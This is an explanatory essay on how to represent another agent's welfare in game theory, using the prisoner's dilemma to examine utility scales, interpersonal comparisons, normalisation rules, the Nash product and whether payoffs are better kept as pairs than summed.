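# One number or several: how to represent the welfare of other agents

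## What a utility number says, and why a pair of them poses a problem

In game theory and economics, a utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Each agent has its own utility function, so when there are two agents, each outcome has two numbers, and anyone modeling concern for others has to decide how those numbers relate. A common model of an altruist adds the other agent's number to the altruist's own. Critics doubt that one agent can observe the other's number, that the two numbers share a unit, or that a single number is enough to describe how well another agent is doing.

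The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two suspects are held separately. Each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). Each table entry is a payoff pair (x, y), where x goes to player A, who picks the row, and y goes to player B, who picks the column.

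| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| A defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and end up at (1, 1), although both would prefer (2, 2).

A writer on an online forum asked how this game would look to two perfectly selfless players, and answered by adding the two numbers in each cell.

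| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | (4, 4) | (3, 3) |
| A defects | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

Now each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The same writer offered a version that might be more realistic, in which even selfless people get angry at being cheated. Mutual cooperation gives (4, 4), mutual defection gives (1, 1), and when only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the cheat gets 3. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, but unlike with the simple sum, mutual distrust can keep both players at (1, 1), because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting and −1 by cooperating.

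Altruism does not always work this well. Tilley, in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, notes that several philosophers had already shown that altruists can face prisoner's dilemmas, though he describes one kind of altruism that prevents them. Suppose each player in the first table adds a quarter of the other's payoff to their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2.5 to each and mutual defection 1.25, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0.75. Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to the mutual defection that results.

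A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that we have no access to each other's utility functions. The commenter suggested treating the two players' utilities as incomparable dimensions and writing "X + Yi" instead of "X, Y", as with complex numbers. On this view, an altruistic A has a conversion function that turns the reward A perceives B to be getting into something A values, and A never adds B's utility itself to anything. B also has a conversion function, which may differ from A's. The commenter added that people often convert badly because they confuse what benefits B with what they imagine they would want in B's place, or with what they think B ought to want.

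The post's writer mostly conceded, replying that adding utilities was a very simplified version of altruism and that real altruists don't add another person's utility function to their own as if they could read it. That settles the point about access, but not whether the sum would make sense for someone who *could* read the other's utility function. That depends on what the numbers are.

### From preferences to numbers

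A's preferences are a ranking of outcomes, in which A prefers one outcome to another or is indifferent between them. An *ordinal* utility function records only this ranking, so the numbers 3, 2, 1, 0 and the numbers 1000, 2, 1, −50 describe the same A equally well. In a *cardinal* utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also mean something.

In the 1930s and 1940s economists rebuilt their subject on preferences and tried to get rid of utility as a quantity, along with the old link to utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Almost at once, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived this quantitative, or cardinal, utility in their work on uncertainty and games, as Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002). They needed it because someone who faces a gamble has to weigh outcomes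 by their probabilities, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the solution to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how the agent ranks the outcomes. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in 1944.

Their method uses lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* emphasises that the derivation is axiomatic. One can construct the utility function only after making four assumptions about the agent's preferences over lotteries.

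- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. There are no pairs that the agent simply cannot rank.
- Transitivity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the agent prefers X to Z.
- Continuity. If X is best, Y is in the middle and Z is worst, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as getting Y for certain. This excludes, for instance, an outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however tiny, for the sake of an ordinary gain.
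- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, the agent also prefers "X on heads, Z on tails" to "Y on heads, Z on tails", and likewise for any other odds. Z is the same either way, so it should not affect the choice, a requirement that *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* illustrates with a puzzle known as Allais' paradox.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets all four conditions has a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of *u* over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

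To construct player A's utility numbers, we assign 3 to A's best outcome, where A defects while B cooperates, and 0 to A's worst, where A cooperates while B defects. We then offer A a choice between mutual cooperation for certain and a lottery with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst, and vary *p* until A is indifferent. If A is indifferent at *p* = 2/3, mutual cooperation gets the number 2, because 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. If A is indifferent between mutual defection and the lottery at *p* = 1/3, mutual defection gets a 1, which completes A's half of the table.

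The choice of 3 and 0 as the ends of the scale, however, was arbitrary. Had the ends been 35 and 5, the same answers from A would have given mutual cooperation a utility of 2/3 × 35 + 1/3 × 5 = 25 and mutual defection a utility of 15. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 10, plus 5. In general, replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number, changes the expected utility of every lottery from E to *a*E + *b*. The ranking of lotteries stays the same, so the two functions describe exactly the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

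Changing the scale keeps equal steps equal. The step from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is as large as the step from mutual cooperation to A's best outcome, both on the old scale (1 and 1) and on the new one (10 and 10). But the ratio between two utilities can change. Mutual cooperation has twice the utility of mutual defection for A on the old scale (2 and 1), but not on the new one (25 and 15). And since the theorem fixes neither A's unit nor B's, it doesn't justify adding a number on one's scale to a number on the other's.

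The surviving facts are also only about choices among gambles. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* stresses that this utility is cardinal only in relation to lotteries. A's answer of 2/3 shows which gambles A would take, but it might reflect how much A would enjoy each outcome, how much A dislikes risk, or both. So without some further assumption, A could not infer how strongly B feels about anything, even from a complete record of B's choices among gambles.

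### What the dilemma needs and what the sum needs

The prisoner's dilemma itself requires almost none of this. Call the payoffs T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the game, in its simplest form, by the ordering T > R > P > S alone. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defection is better, and the argument never compares A's payoffs with B's.

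The judgment that (1, 1) is a bad result requires equally few assumptions. It rests on Pareto dominance. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good for both players and better for at least one. Both players do better at (2, 2) than at (1, 1), so (2, 2) dominates, and stretching or shifting either player's scale cannot change that. But this is the only pair of outcomes in the table that Pareto dominance ranks. Neither (3, 0) nor (2, 2) dominates the other, for example, because A prefers the first and B the second.

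Adding the payoffs fills these gaps, with 4 for (2, 2) against 3 for (3, 0), but it uses information that the dilemma never used. If the payoffs are only ordinal, we can replace the lone defector's 3 with a 5 and still have the same prisoner's dilemma, because the ranking is unchanged. The sums are now 4 for mutual cooperation, 5 when exactly one player defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Two perfectly selfless players would now want one of them to defect, and they would have to work out which. The forum writer's result therefore holds only if the differences between payoffs are meaningful and the two players' scales match.

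### What "payoff" can mean

So far "payoff" has meant whatever is in the cells. Writers on altruism use the word for at least four things, and they can switch from one to another within an argument without anyone noticing.

A *personal payoff* is what an outcome is worth to an agent before any concern for others is counted. An *all-in utility* reflects everything the agent cares about, including other people. *Welfare* is how well an agent's life goes for that agent. *Reward*, in reinforcement learning, is the numerical signal, scalar or vector, that an artificial agent is trained to accumulate. When a father sits up all night with a sick child, his personal payoff is low because he is tired and bored. His all-in utility is as high as it could be in the circumstances, because there is nothing he would rather do. Philosophers disagree about whether the night was good or bad for his welfare.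 Reward doesn't apply here, unless the word is used loosely for any benefit, as the forum commenter used it.

The slide is hard to see in the story of the two prisoners, because the story stipulates that both care far more about their own freedom than about each other. Years in prison, personal payoff and all-in utility therefore all rank the outcomes the same way. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on how to picture the game, objects to this. It argues that when the cells contain dollars or jail terms, readers have to pretend that they are entirely selfish, which no neurologically intact human being can do. A reader who feels drawn to cooperate may simply have all-in utilities that differ from the numbers in the table, in which case they are playing a different game.

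Biology has a version of the same problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that repeated games can teach us something about how cooperation evolved, because a local quantity, such as the amount of food an animal gets, sometimes has a total over time that correlates with fitness. But he would prefer not to call this quantity utility. Food is a resource, and how much an extra unit benefits an animal presumably depends on how much the animal has already eaten.

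The forum exchange was also about this. The post was mainly about couples who want to stay together but disagree about, say, whether to eat meat at home. Its table gives (11, 10) if they both go along with eating meat, (10, 11) if neither does, and (0, 0) if they can't agree and split up. The commenter objected that 11 is a utility only if it already includes everything else on the person's mind, such as whether their partner really loves them. The writer answered that the table was meant to be correct only for the special case in which some outside power picks both people's actions. When they choose for themselves, each may be hurt that the other would risk a relationship worth 10 points over a difference of 1, and the true payoffs are lower. This reply is consistent, but it means that the printed numbers are not the all-in utilities of people who make their own choices, which are the utilities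 that would predict what the couple do.

The difference matters for the altruist's sum. If the 2s and 3s are personal payoffs, A's payoff plus B's could be A's all-in utility. If they are all-in utilities, A's number already includes any concern A has for B, so adding B's number may count that concern twice.

### Four separate questions

The commenter's objection began with access to other people's utility and went on, within a sentence or so, to incomparable dimensions. The writer's reply dealt with access only. Between them they ran together four questions that can have different answers:

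- Can A know B's utility?
- Can anyone compare B's utility with A's?
- Are A's own preferences complete?
- Is B's welfare itself a single quantity?

Whether A knows B's welfare and whether that welfare can be compared with A's are separate questions. If B gives A a truthful list of all of B's preferences over lotteries, A knows B's utility function as well as anyone could, but can't tell from the list whether one unit on B's scale is more or less than one unit on A's. If instead A and B have such similar nervous systems that the same burn hurts both equally, a comparison of their pains has a correct answer, but A may not know that B has been burned.

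Whether A's preferences are complete is a separate question from whether A's and B's utilities can be measured in a common unit. A preference is incomplete if it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Suppose A cannot choose between (3, 0) and (2, 2). If A is indifferent, a small bonus should settle the choice, and A will take (3.1, 0) over (2, 2). If A still cannot choose after the bonus, A was not indifferent, and A's preferences have a gap. This could happen even if A knows B's utility perfectly and has a common unit to measure it in, because A might not have decided how much B should count. The lack of a common unit doesn't force a gap either. People often judge one act to be better than another without being able to say by how many units. If A looks only at their own payoff and uses B's to break ties, A can rank every payoff pair without comparing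 the two scales.

B might have to choose between a job that pays $12,000 a month with 20 days of holiday and one that pays $15,000 with 10 days. Money and free time are different goods, and a friend who wants the best for B might reasonably keep track of both. B may still have a firm preference between the jobs, and between all other combinations of pay and holiday, in which case one utility function represents B's choices. So welfare can have several parts even when preference is complete. The commenter's "X + Yi" keeps A and B apart, but it doesn't separate the parts of B's welfare, because it describes everything that happens to B with the one number Y.

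## Whether two agents' utilities can be compared

Even if A knows all of B's preferences over lotteries, the unit on B's utility scale remains arbitrary. The original table used 2, 3, 0 and 1 for B's utilities, but A could equally well divide them all by four.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.75) |
| A defects | (3, 0) | (1, 0.25) |

If B cooperates, a selfless A who adds the two numbers now gets a total of 2.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If B defects, A's totals are 0.75 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting. Defection is therefore dominant again for A, even though A gives B's number the same weight as its own. If B is also selfless and adds the same numbers, B cooperates whatever A does, and the two altruists end up with A's best outcome and B's worst. Neither agent has changed since the original table, where adding the payoffs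 led both to cooperate. In general, both cooperate if one of B's original units counts for more than half but less than twice as much as one of A's units. Outside that range, one cooperates and the other defects.

A already has all the information about B's preferences, but that information doesn't determine the unit of B's utility. To keep the sum, A has to choose that unit using something else, such as how strongly B feels, or argue that one choice of unit is fairer than the others.

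### The case against comparison

Many economists have thought that nothing could fix the unit. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) quotes several of them. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that A cannot measure what happens in B's mind by introspection, and neither can B measure what happens in A's.
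2. A therefore has to infer B's feelings from B's behaviour and other outward signs.
3. The same outward signs fit many different scales. William Stanley Jevons pointed out that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If everything affected it a thousand times more strongly, nobody could ever discover the difference, because people weigh each motive only against other motives in their own minds.
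4. If no evidence could settle a comparison, the comparison has no meaning. Kenneth Arrow based his theory of collective choice in 1951 on the view that comparisons of different people's utilities are meaningless.

In 1957, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described comparing two people's utilities as a measurement problem. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) uses the passage as its epigraph. We can compare two thermometers with different scales by putting both in ice water and then in boiling water, but there seems to be no similar "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units of utility are related.

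The first two steps are about hidden utility and seem right, although they apply to much else that people know about one another. The third step repeats the rescaling example, but Jevons applies it to feelings as well as choices. The fourth step is the most doubtful. List calls a claim *underdetermined* if the evidence is consistent with it but doesn't imply it, and *indeterminate* if, in addition, no fact makes it true or false. Jevons's example shows at most that comparisons are underdetermined. It seems to presuppose that there is a fact, since one mind could not be a thousand times more susceptible than another if "more susceptible" meant nothing. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* also distinguishes whether the evidence determines a comparison from whether the comparison has a factual basis.

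### Replies from the similarity of people

The economist John Harsanyi was the best-known defender of comparisons. His 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, grants that critics had discredited the naive idea of welfare as a sum of utilities that people can measure and compare by intuition. But he thought doubts like Jevons's were bad science. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant observable respect, there is no reason to suppose that they differ in some unobservable one. So if A and B have the same preferences and react to a burn with the same cry and expression, and pull their hands away equally fast, A should assume that it hurts B as much as it would hurt A.

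People usually differ, though, and Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, tries to extend the argument to them. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert might give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most, even though the friends may have quite different tastes. Harsanyi supposes that genes, education and experience explain all such differences. If R stands for everything about B's psychology that affects B's utility, then B's utility in a situation x is V(x, R), where the function V describes the laws of human psychology and is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but this doesn't make our judgments meaningless. He also doubts that he could tell whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

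I think this answers the fourth step of the sceptical argument better than it answers the third.

The choices of people with characteristics R show only how they rank lotteries. If we divide all their values of V by four, the new V fits their choices equally well. Harsanyi's principle rules this out when two people are alike, but it gives much less guidance when they aren't.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1995 that people compare utilities by simulation. A imagines being in B's situation, with B's beliefs and tastes, and sees how A reacts. Because the reaction occurs in A's own mind, A can compare its strength with that of A's other feelings, so simulation provides a common unit. But it will mislead A if B feels much more or less strongly than A would in the same situation. A could simulate a B who feels everything a thousand times more strongly and never notice the difference.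 So simulation also depends on the assumption that people are similar.

More evidence about B would not remove the need to assume that the same measurement indicates the same utility in everyone. List imagines that we know all of B's choices and have perfect measurements of B's facial expressions, heart rate and brain activity. We could still multiply B's utility by ten and suppose that B shows only a tenth as much outward reaction per unit of utility, and every prediction would stay the same. We need the assumption to rule this out. A realist accepts it as true, perhaps because feelings just are physical states of a certain kind. A pragmatist accepts it because it is the simplest hypothesis. A sceptic replies that science gives us no reason to make any assumption about how measurements relate to utility in different people.

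List agrees with the pragmatist that comparisons are possible even if the evidence doesn't determine them. He compares them to translation. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a foreign speaker agrees to "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit is present. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable adjustments elsewhere both translations fit everything the speaker does. Translators still choose "rabbit" rather than conclude that translation is impossible. This seems a good reason to keep making everyday comparisons, but it is a weaker reason to trust comparisons between people, or other agents, who differ so much that no hypothesis about their feelings is clearly the simplest.

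In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. If mutual cooperation is ten such steps better than mutual defection for B and five steps better for A, B gains twice as much. This unit would measure feeling, so it wouldn't depend on how anyone scales the utilities that represent B's choices. But the comparison assumes that one barely perceptible step matters equally in everyone. If B notices finer differences than A, B's ten steps might cover no more happiness than A's five.

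### Levels, gains and zero points

A comparison of two agents' utilities can be about levels ("A is better off than B") or gains ("B would gain twice as much as A"). Harsanyi credits Amartya Sen with pointing out in 1970 that either kind of comparison might be possible without the other. Different rules for judging outcomes also need different kinds of comparison.

To add utilities, we must be able to compare one agent's gains with another's. If we add 10 to all of B's numbers in the original table, every sum goes up by 10 and the ranking of outcomes stays the same, so it doesn't matter where B's scale starts. Harsanyi notes that most everyday comparisons are between gains. The owner of the concert ticket wants to know who would gain the most from it, not who is already happiest.

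The *maximin* rule ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, so it requires utility levels that can be compared between people. Harsanyi associates it with a utility-based version of John Rawls's theory of justice. In the original table, maximin selects mutual cooperation, where the lower number is 2. If we add 10 to B's numbers, A is always worse off than B, and maximin selects A's lone defection, at (3, 10). Squaring everyone's original numbers doesn't change the maximin ranking, because it preserves the order of all levels. Mutual cooperation becomes (4, 4) and a lone defection becomes (9, 0) or (0, 9), so mutual cooperation still has the highest minimum, but a lone defection now has the higher sum.

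List adds comparisons with a zero point that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain. We could then say that A is above zero and B below it, even if we could not otherwise compare their levels or gains.

| Rule | What it compares between agents | Changes of scale that leave its ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Nothing | Any change to one agent's scale that preserves the order of that agent's numbers |
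| Sum | Gains | Shifting each scale separately, stretching all scales by the same factor |
| Minimum | Levels | Any change that preserves order, if it is the same for everyone |
| Product of utilities above zero | Proportional gains from a fixed zero | Stretching each scale separately, with the zeros kept in place |

These distinctions matter for Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow wanted a procedure that turns any set of individual utility functions into a collective ranking. It should put x above y whenever everyone has more utility in x, rank each pair of options using only people's utilities for those two options, and have no dictator whose strict preferences always win. With three or more options, no procedure can meet these conditions if it uses only each person's ranking of the options. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't help by themselves, because the impossibility remains when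 each person's scale is cardinal but the scales can't be compared. List surveys eight assumptions about what information utilities contain, and a suitable procedure exists exactly when the assumption lets us compare people's utility levels, gains or positions relative to zero.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) applies this theory to an artificial policymaker. It calls the agent aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. It measures social welfare with a *power mean*, which raises each utility to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. The power mean is the ordinary average when q = 1 and approaches the minimum as q falls towards minus infinity. For q = 0 the paper uses the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as the product of the utilities does. The appropriate q depends largely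 on what we can measure and compare, so whether an agent is aligned by the paper's definition depends on how its designers answered Sen's question.

If agents have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and we can compare their levels of welfare, we can also compare their gains. Harsanyi shows that two matching levels are enough. Suppose A's worst outcome is exactly as bad for A as B's worst is for B, and their best outcomes are equally good for them. Then the distance from 0 to 3 on A's scale equals the distance from 0 to 0.75 on B's scale in the rescaled table. One of B's units is therefore worth four of A's, and adding the utilities in a common unit leads both players to cooperate again.

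### Normalising each agent's scale

*Range normalisation* applies this idea to everyone by giving each agent's worst outcome the number 0 and best outcome the number 1. Mutual cooperation then becomes 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3 for both players, whether or not we first divided B's numbers by four. The players' numbers add up to 4/3 for mutual cooperation, 1 when exactly one player defects and 2/3 for mutual defection, so a selfless player cooperates. Economists call the rule that adds utilities normalised this way *relative utilitarianism*.

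Range normalisation treats everyone's best and worst outcomes as equally far apart. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is right if utility means only how fully an agent's preferences are satisfied, since nobody's preferences can be more than fully satisfied. But Hausman didn't think this was the morally relevant notion of welfare. If A has to choose between two flavours of ice cream while B's life is at stake, range normalisation counts A's getting the better flavour as being as large a gain as B's survival.

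The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add to the original table an outcome (0, 30), in which B inherits a fortune and A gets nothing. A's range is still 3, but B's is now 30, so we divide A's numbers by 3 and B's by 30. If B cooperates, A gets about 0.73 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If B defects, A gets 0.1 from cooperating and about 0.37 from defecting. Defection is dominant again because we added an outcome that neither player can bring about.

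*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Arrow called the range-normalised sum "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this kind of dependence. It proposes measuring each agent's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes and lotteries that no alternative dominates. If the extra outcome were (0, −27), a disaster for B, B's ordinary range would again be 30 and A would again defect. But mutual cooperation dominates this outcome, so B's range over the frontier stays at 3. The inheritance remains a problem because it is B's best outcome and nothing dominates it.

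Gonczarowski and Segev derive their measure of inefficiency from six axioms, which include treating all individuals alike and keeping differences in inefficiency the same when irrelevant alternatives are removed. The axioms determine a unique measure, up to the choice of one overall unit, without assuming any comparison of utilities in advance. Gonczarowski and Segev use the measure to assess a method of allocating objects without money, in which people take turns in random order and each picks a favourite from what is left. No method that uses only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can have a worst-case inefficiency more than 28 per cent lower. This shows that a normalised scale can be useful for judging institutions, but it isn't evidence that one normalised unit feels the same to everybody.

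*Variance normalisation* uses the spread of all of an agent's numbers instead of only the highest and lowest. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which each agent's utilities sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. This also undoes the division by four, since dividing B's numbers by four divides their spread by four too. But with the inheritance on the list, one of B's original units counts for only about 0.10 of one of A's, well below the half that A needs to cooperate. Variance normalisation also depends on how finely we describe the options. If we split one outcome into "on a rainy day" and "on a sunny day", the range stays the same, but the variance can change.

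Durand and colleagues wanted a neutral reference point for studying voters' preferences, not a measure of anyone's welfare, and they state that adding utilities without a common unit has no unique result. If u and v are two voters' utilities, 2u + v and u + 3v are both legitimate sums, and they usually represent different preferences. They prove that the preferences represented by such sums are exactly those that respect every preference the voters share. So if two agents can add their utilities in any units they like, they can only be sure to agree on the preferences they already shared.

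### The Nash product and money

The *Nash product* avoids the choice of units. It multiplies the players' gains over a *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if they fail to agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a natural disagreement point because each player can secure at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation then gives each player a gain of 1, for a product of 1, while a lone defection leaves the other player below the disagreement point. Dividing B's numbers by four divides every product by four, so the ranking stays the same.

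The product does depend on the disagreement point. Suppose A has a fallback worth 2 and B has one worth 0. Mutual cooperation now gains A nothing, so its product is 0. A lottery with probability *p* of A's best outcome and 1 − *p* of mutual cooperation is worth 2 + *p* to A and 2 − 2*p* to B. The product of the gains is *p*(2 − 2*p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2, so the rule selects a coin toss between the two outcomes, with an expected value of 2.5 for A and only 1 for B. This might be a sensible forecast of how two people would bargain, since A has less to lose if the talks fail, but it is much less clear that an altruist should care less about B because B has a poor fallback. Outside bargaining, there may be no disagreement point. Gonczarowski and Segev cite a version of the product that relies instead on an outcome everyone considers worst, such as the death of every member of society.

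Money can provide a common unit if everyone's preferences are *quasilinear*, meaning that utility is the amount of money someone has plus a number that depends on everything else. An extra dollar then adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, whatever else they have. Caradonna and Raines use this case to introduce their theory. Suppose each step on the original scale is worth $2,000 to A and $500 to B. If B cooperates, the total is $5,000 when A cooperates and $6,000 when A defects, so A defects. These totals are proportional to those in the rescaled table.

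When utilities are quasilinear, money is a common unit, but only of willingness to pay. Quasilinearity requires that what B would pay for something doesn't depend on how much money B has, which is rarely true for large stakes. If B offers only $500 because B is poor, A can't infer that B has little to gain.

### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines generalise the example of money. Their *virtual commodity* is a rule that changes any state of affairs *x* by an amount *t*, where we write the changed state as φ*ₜ*(*x*). Adding nothing must leave *x* as it was, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. The rule could be to give someone *t* more apples, but it could also be to increase everything they consume by a certain percentage, or to move probability from bad prizes to good ones. A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function *u* if

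*u*(φ*ₜ*(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

for every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*. Caradonna and Raines prove that every sufficiently smooth utility function has such a unit, and that the choice of unit fixes everything about the function except its zero. Since we can define φ without mentioning anyone's preferences, it can serve as the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa were missing. Several agents' utilities are comparable, in this sense, if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

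A common unit has to be something that everyone wants more of, so sometimes none exists. For example, if three heirs divide a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share, they have no common unit because no change is better for all three.

If we know the utility functions, we can test for a common unit by looking at their gradients. The gradient of a utility function at a point shows the direction in which utility rises fastest, and how fast. If the number of independent directions among the gradients is the same everywhere, the utilities are comparable exactly when no weighted sum of the gradients is ever zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples with three households, the gradients cancel when given the weights 6, −9 and 4. If some small change raised each household's utility at the rate of one unit, the weighted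 sum of their utilities would rise at the rate of 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. But this sum cannot change to a first approximation, because the gradients cancel, so no such change exists and the households have no common unit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both the original numbers and the rescaled ones pass this test. With the original numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from mutual defection to mutual cooperation adds 0.01 to each player's expected utility, so this change can serve as a common unit. With the rescaled numbers, we can move 2.5 points from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and another 0.5 points from A's lone defection to B's. A's expected utility rises by 0.025 − 0.015 = 0.01. B's rises by 0.04 on the original scale, which is also 0.01 after we divide by four. A selfless A would make opposite choices under these two units.

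If two agents have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their preferences are neither identical nor exactly opposed, the test allows any ratio between their units. If their preferences are identical, it allows only a one-to-one ratio, because a change that raises one agent's utility by 1 must also raise the other's by 1. This agrees with Harsanyi's view that we should treat similar people as having equal utilities, but for a different reason.

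For groups whose members all prefer more money, Caradonna and Raines find that three standard ways of combining preferences over lotteries with money prizes differ only in the unit.

- If the unit moves fixed amounts of probability between prizes, in a direction that everyone likes, the result is a weighted sum of expected utilities, the form that Harsanyi derived in his aggregation theorem. The direction determines the weights.
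- If the unit moves probability straight from the lowest prize to the highest, everyone's range has the same length and the result is relative utilitarianism.
- If the unit increases the probabilities of all prizes except the lowest by the same proportion, it multiplies everyone's utility above the lowest prize by the same factor. The comparable utilities are then logarithms, and adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying, so the result is the Nash product.

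When a group is large and its preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these and mixtures of them. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner has to add the utilities if the planner uses only comparisons in the common unit, treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences and judges each pair of options separately. Arrow once said that he had no objection to adding utilities, but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Caradonna and Raines can answer him, but there are usually many possible units, each giving a different answer. They say that choosing among the units takes further economic or normative considerations.

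They claim only that a planner can consistently treat different people's utilities as having a common unit, and they say plainly that this is not a theory of what people feel. So it doesn't help A work out whether prison would be worse for B than for A.

In Caradonna and Raines's example of a tax reform, the choice of unit determines which good the government should tax. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. A standard approach measures each household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. On this measure the total loss is about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the government should tax the second. These are also the utilities whose gradients cancel in the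 test above, and Caradonna and Raines call their sum incoherent. They take logarithms of these utilities instead, whose common unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. The losses are then about 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the first good.

The disagreement is mostly about the third household, which has twice the income of the others and buys mainly the first good. In the income-based sum, a 1 per cent loss to this household counts two and a half to three times as much as a 1 per cent loss to one of the others. In the logarithmic sum, the two losses count equally. A common unit doesn't determine how to weight these losses. Many people would find equal treatment of equal percentages fairer, but one could also argue that a poor household suffers more from losing 1 per cent of what it has.

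## Treating each agent's welfare as a separate dimension

The many ways to choose a common unit give different answers, so A might decline to choose one. A can instead write each outcome as the pair (x, y) and compare outcomes only as far as the pairs allow, as the forum commenter proposed with "X + Yi".

The best reason to keep the two payoffs as a pair is that the pair contains exactly what A knows about them. A total of 3 could come from (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 2), whereas A can calculate the sum, the minimum or the Nash product from the pair later, if there is a reason to use one of them. Dividing B's numbers by four reversed the choice of a selfless A who adds, but it doesn't affect comparisons of each number separately. Two people who disagree about how much B should count can also agree on the pairs and see that they differ only about the exchange rate.

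The lack of a common unit for A's and B's utilities is a good reason to write them down as pairs, but it doesn't show that nobody can rank the pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two senses of "incommensurable". In the weaker sense, two things are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. Oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even though nobody can say how much better. In the stronger sense, neither thing is better and they aren't equally good. Lacking a common unit makes the utilities incommensurable only in the weaker sense, so A may still be able to rank (3, 0) against (2, 2).

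### Complex numbers and pairs

A complex number has the form x + yi, where i² = −1. Adding and scaling complex numbers suits payoffs well, but ordinary pairs of real numbers can be added and scaled in the same way, because both operations treat the two parts separately. If both players cooperate in one round and A defects alone in the next, the total is (2 + 2i) + 3 = 5 + 2i, so A has 5 over the two rounds and B has 2. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has the expected payoff ½ × 3 + ½ × 3i = 1.5 + 1.5i.

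Complex numbers add multiplication to pairs, but multiplication has no sensible meaning for welfare. The square of 2 + 2i is 4 + 8i − 4 = 8i, which would mean 0 for A and 8 for B, although the two players started in the same position. Multiplying by i turns (x, y) into (−y, x), which makes B's gain A's loss instead of swapping the players' positions. The results also depend on B's unit. If we divide B's numbers by four, the square becomes (2 + 0.5i)² = 3.75 + 2i, so changing only B's scale has moved A's part from 0 to 3.75. The rule i² = −1 converts amounts on B's scale into amounts on A's, so anyone who multiplies these numbers is using an exchange rate, which the notation was supposed to avoid.

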